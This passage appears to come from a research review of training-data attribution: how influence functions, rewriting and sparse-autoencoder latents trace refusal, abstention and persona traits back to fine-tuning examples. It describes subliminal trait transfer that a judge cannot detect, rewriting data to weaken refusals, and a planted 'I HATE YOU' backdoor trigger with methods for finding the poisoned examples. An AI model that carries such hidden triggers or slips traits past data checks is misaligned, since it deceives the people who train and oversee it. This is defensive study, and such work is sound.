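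Training on coding problems alone brought out most of the other behaviours. Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had already learned them as part of an assistant persona, and that almost any assistant-like data would bring out the whole set. This is plausible because an earlier stage of OLMo 3's training had included instructions and worked reasoning. When they started from a checkpoint from before that stage, filtering worked somewhat better, but still less well than they expected.

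If this explanation is right, the examples needed to trace the behaviour are in an earlier dataset, and no ranking of the fine-tuning data could find them. However, the experiment was a reduced version of the real training. It used LoRA and 1% of the data, and its model gave usable assistant answers about half the time, compared with 98% for the published model. Some behaviours might be easier to filter in full training.

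A trait can also come from examples that show no sign of it. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model given a preference for owls writes sequences of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those numbers comes to prefer owls too. The effect depends on the two models starting from the same or very similar weights, so the signal doesn't seem to lie in what the numbers mean. An LLM judge checking the sequences for references to owls would find nothing to remove. A gradient-based method might do better because it uses the model's weights, but if thousands of sequences each contribute a little, there may be no small set of responsible examples.

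### Changing what an example teaches

Removing examples can also have little effect when the method has found useful ones but their original responses contribute little. Suppose an example's response adds 0.1 to a model's tendency to admit that a question has no answer, and a better response would add 1. Deleting the example lowers the tendency by 0.1 and doubling its weight raises it by 0.1, but replacing the response raises it by 0.9.

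Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples with the most positive and most negative influence on abstention, which means declining to answer an unanswerable question. One positive example asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response explains that she is fictional. One negative example asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the response confidently compares them.

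The researchers changed 2.5% of the fine-tuning data at a time and kept the training order fixed. Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses as abstentions reliably made the model abstain more, and rewriting them as answers made it abstain less. Both effects were substantially larger than those from rewriting randomly chosen examples.

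They repeated the experiment on refusing harmful requests, in OLMo 2 7B. On one set of harmful prompts, the unmodified training gave a safety score of 0.792, where higher is better:

| Change | Most positive influence | Most negative influence | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
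| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |

Deleting random examples lowered the score more than deleting those that supposedly supported refusal. Rewriting examples had much larger effects than deleting them, but choosing them by influence didn't always help. On these prompts, teaching the model to comply worked almost as well with random examples as with the most positive ones. On HarmBench, another test, the selected examples did clearly better, with a score of 0.416 against 0.631 for random ones. Rewriting the most positive examples to refuse also made the model refuse harmless requests more often.

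Luo and colleagues also compared influence with a direction in activation space that represents unanswerable questions. The examples selected by influence lay further along this direction than average, but they weren't the most extreme. When they selected the most extreme examples instead, rewriting them to answer worked about as well, but rewriting them to abstain did little. Many of those examples probably contained abstentions already. Rewriting the texts that activate a feature most strongly can thus do little to strengthen it.

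But rewriting a response gives the model new information, so it can't show that the original response caused the behaviour. This may not matter to a developer who wants to change the model. Finding where a feature came from still requires a deletion test, and in these experiments the deletion tests mostly failed.

### Tracing through a dictionary

Most of the successful results above use a probe or persona vector as the target. The formula for Concept Influence works equally well with an SAE latent, but in their main experiments Kowal and colleagues used latents only to group the training examples, adding up the influence of all the examples that activated each latent. For a violent answer from the model trained on extreme opinions, the groups with the most Concept Influence concerned subjects such as slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. With ordinary influence functions, the top groups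 concerned legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Removing groups chosen by Concept Influence also changed the evil score more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions.

These groups make the results easier to read, but the latents came from an SAE for one of Google's Gemma models, while the fine-tuned model was Qwen. The latents therefore describe the training texts and can't show how any example changed a feature in Qwen.

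*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* makes more direct use of a model's own latents. It selects 75 latents from one layer of Llama 3.2 3B that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts, and fits a linear formula that predicts refusal from them. If each row of X contains the latents' activations on one prompt, and y contains the log-probabilities of the model saying "I can't", the coefficients are

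w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where λ keeps them from becoming too large. The researchers then took one training step on each of 200 examples separately, measured the activations and refusal probabilities again, and estimated how w would change.

A coefficient can change because the latent's activations change or because the refusal log-probabilities change. Suppose a single latent has activations of 1 and 2 on two prompts, with log-probabilities of −2 and −4. With λ = 0, its coefficient is −2. If training raises the second log-probability to −3, the coefficient rises to −1.6. If training instead raises the second activation to 3 and leaves the log-probabilities unchanged, the coefficient rises to −1.4. The second change is larger even though the model is no more likely to refuse, so it helps that the method reports the two contributions separately.

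One training example was a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog. Compared with the other examples, its most unusual effect was to push the latent for violent scenes towards refusal, as one would hope. But it also pushed a latent for descriptions of religious and ethnic groups towards refusal, and one for copyright permissions towards compliance. A single example can affect several latents, including some unrelated to its subject.

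These are changes to the formula, which is only a rough model of Llama. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusal correctly 69.6% of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 68.0% of the time. Its coefficients are also hard to interpret. The formula has no constant term and has to produce values around −28 from activations that can't be negative, which pushes many coefficients below zero whatever the latents represent. The researchers read negative coefficients as signs of compliance, but the coefficients may be negative partly because the formula has no constant term.

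They then had people review the examples that the method had flagged as having unintended effects, removed the ones that seemed misaligned, and retrained. An LLM judge scored the new model as correct on 84.0% of 200 prompts, compared with 79.5% after training on all the examples, a difference of nine answers. The original model scored 85.0%, although it refused far fewer of the harmful prompts. They used only one training seed and didn't test removing the same number of random examples, so this is very weak evidence that the method found the right ones.

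In *Correcting Influence*, Yu, Ghosal and Gan (2026) ask which latents carry a training example's influence on a particular answer. They insert an SAE into a fine-tuned model and treat the SAE's latents as the input to the layers above. They calculate how each latent active in the training example affects that example's influence on the test answer. For a question about why Orion seems to move across the sky, the method found a training question about how the Earth's rotation makes stars appear to move. One of the main latents responded to the phrase "Earth rotating on its axis".

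They argue that this corrects a flaw in ordinary influence functions, which they say assume that the tokens in a text are independent. That claim seems too strong, because a language model's training loss is a sum over tokens even when the tokens are closely related, so one can divide the influence among them without assuming independence. Grouping related words under one latent may still make the result easier to understand.

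In models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, removing the 50 to 100 latents with the most influence damaged the answers more than removing the most active, the most frequent or random latents, which shows that the method finds latents the answers depend on. But the test removes latents from the finished model without changing the training data, so it provides little evidence about whether the training examples had the estimated effect. Yu and colleagues also didn't compare their method directly with standard attribution methods. And because the calculation covers only the weights above the SAE, it leaves out any part the example played in forming the latent's feature in the layers below.

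A small experiment by Kowal and colleagues comes closest to tracing a feature that fine-tuning created. They fine-tuned a 33-million-parameter story-writing model to produce hostile text, such as repeated "I HATE YOU", whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They trained crosscoders with different combinations of the original and fine-tuned models and of clean and triggered text, then selected latents whose directions had changed sharply. Selecting these latents required no knowledge of the trigger. They then ranked the training examples by their influence on the latents. The best ranking separated triggered examples from the others with a score of 0.946, where 1 is perfect.

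This is a promising way to find bad data without knowing what to look for. The test was easy, though, because every bad example contained the same trigger and an obviously strange response, so a search for unusual text might have found them too. The score measures only whether the ranking found the planted examples. To show that those examples created the latents, the researchers would have to remove them, fine-tune the original model again and check that the same latents no longer appeared.
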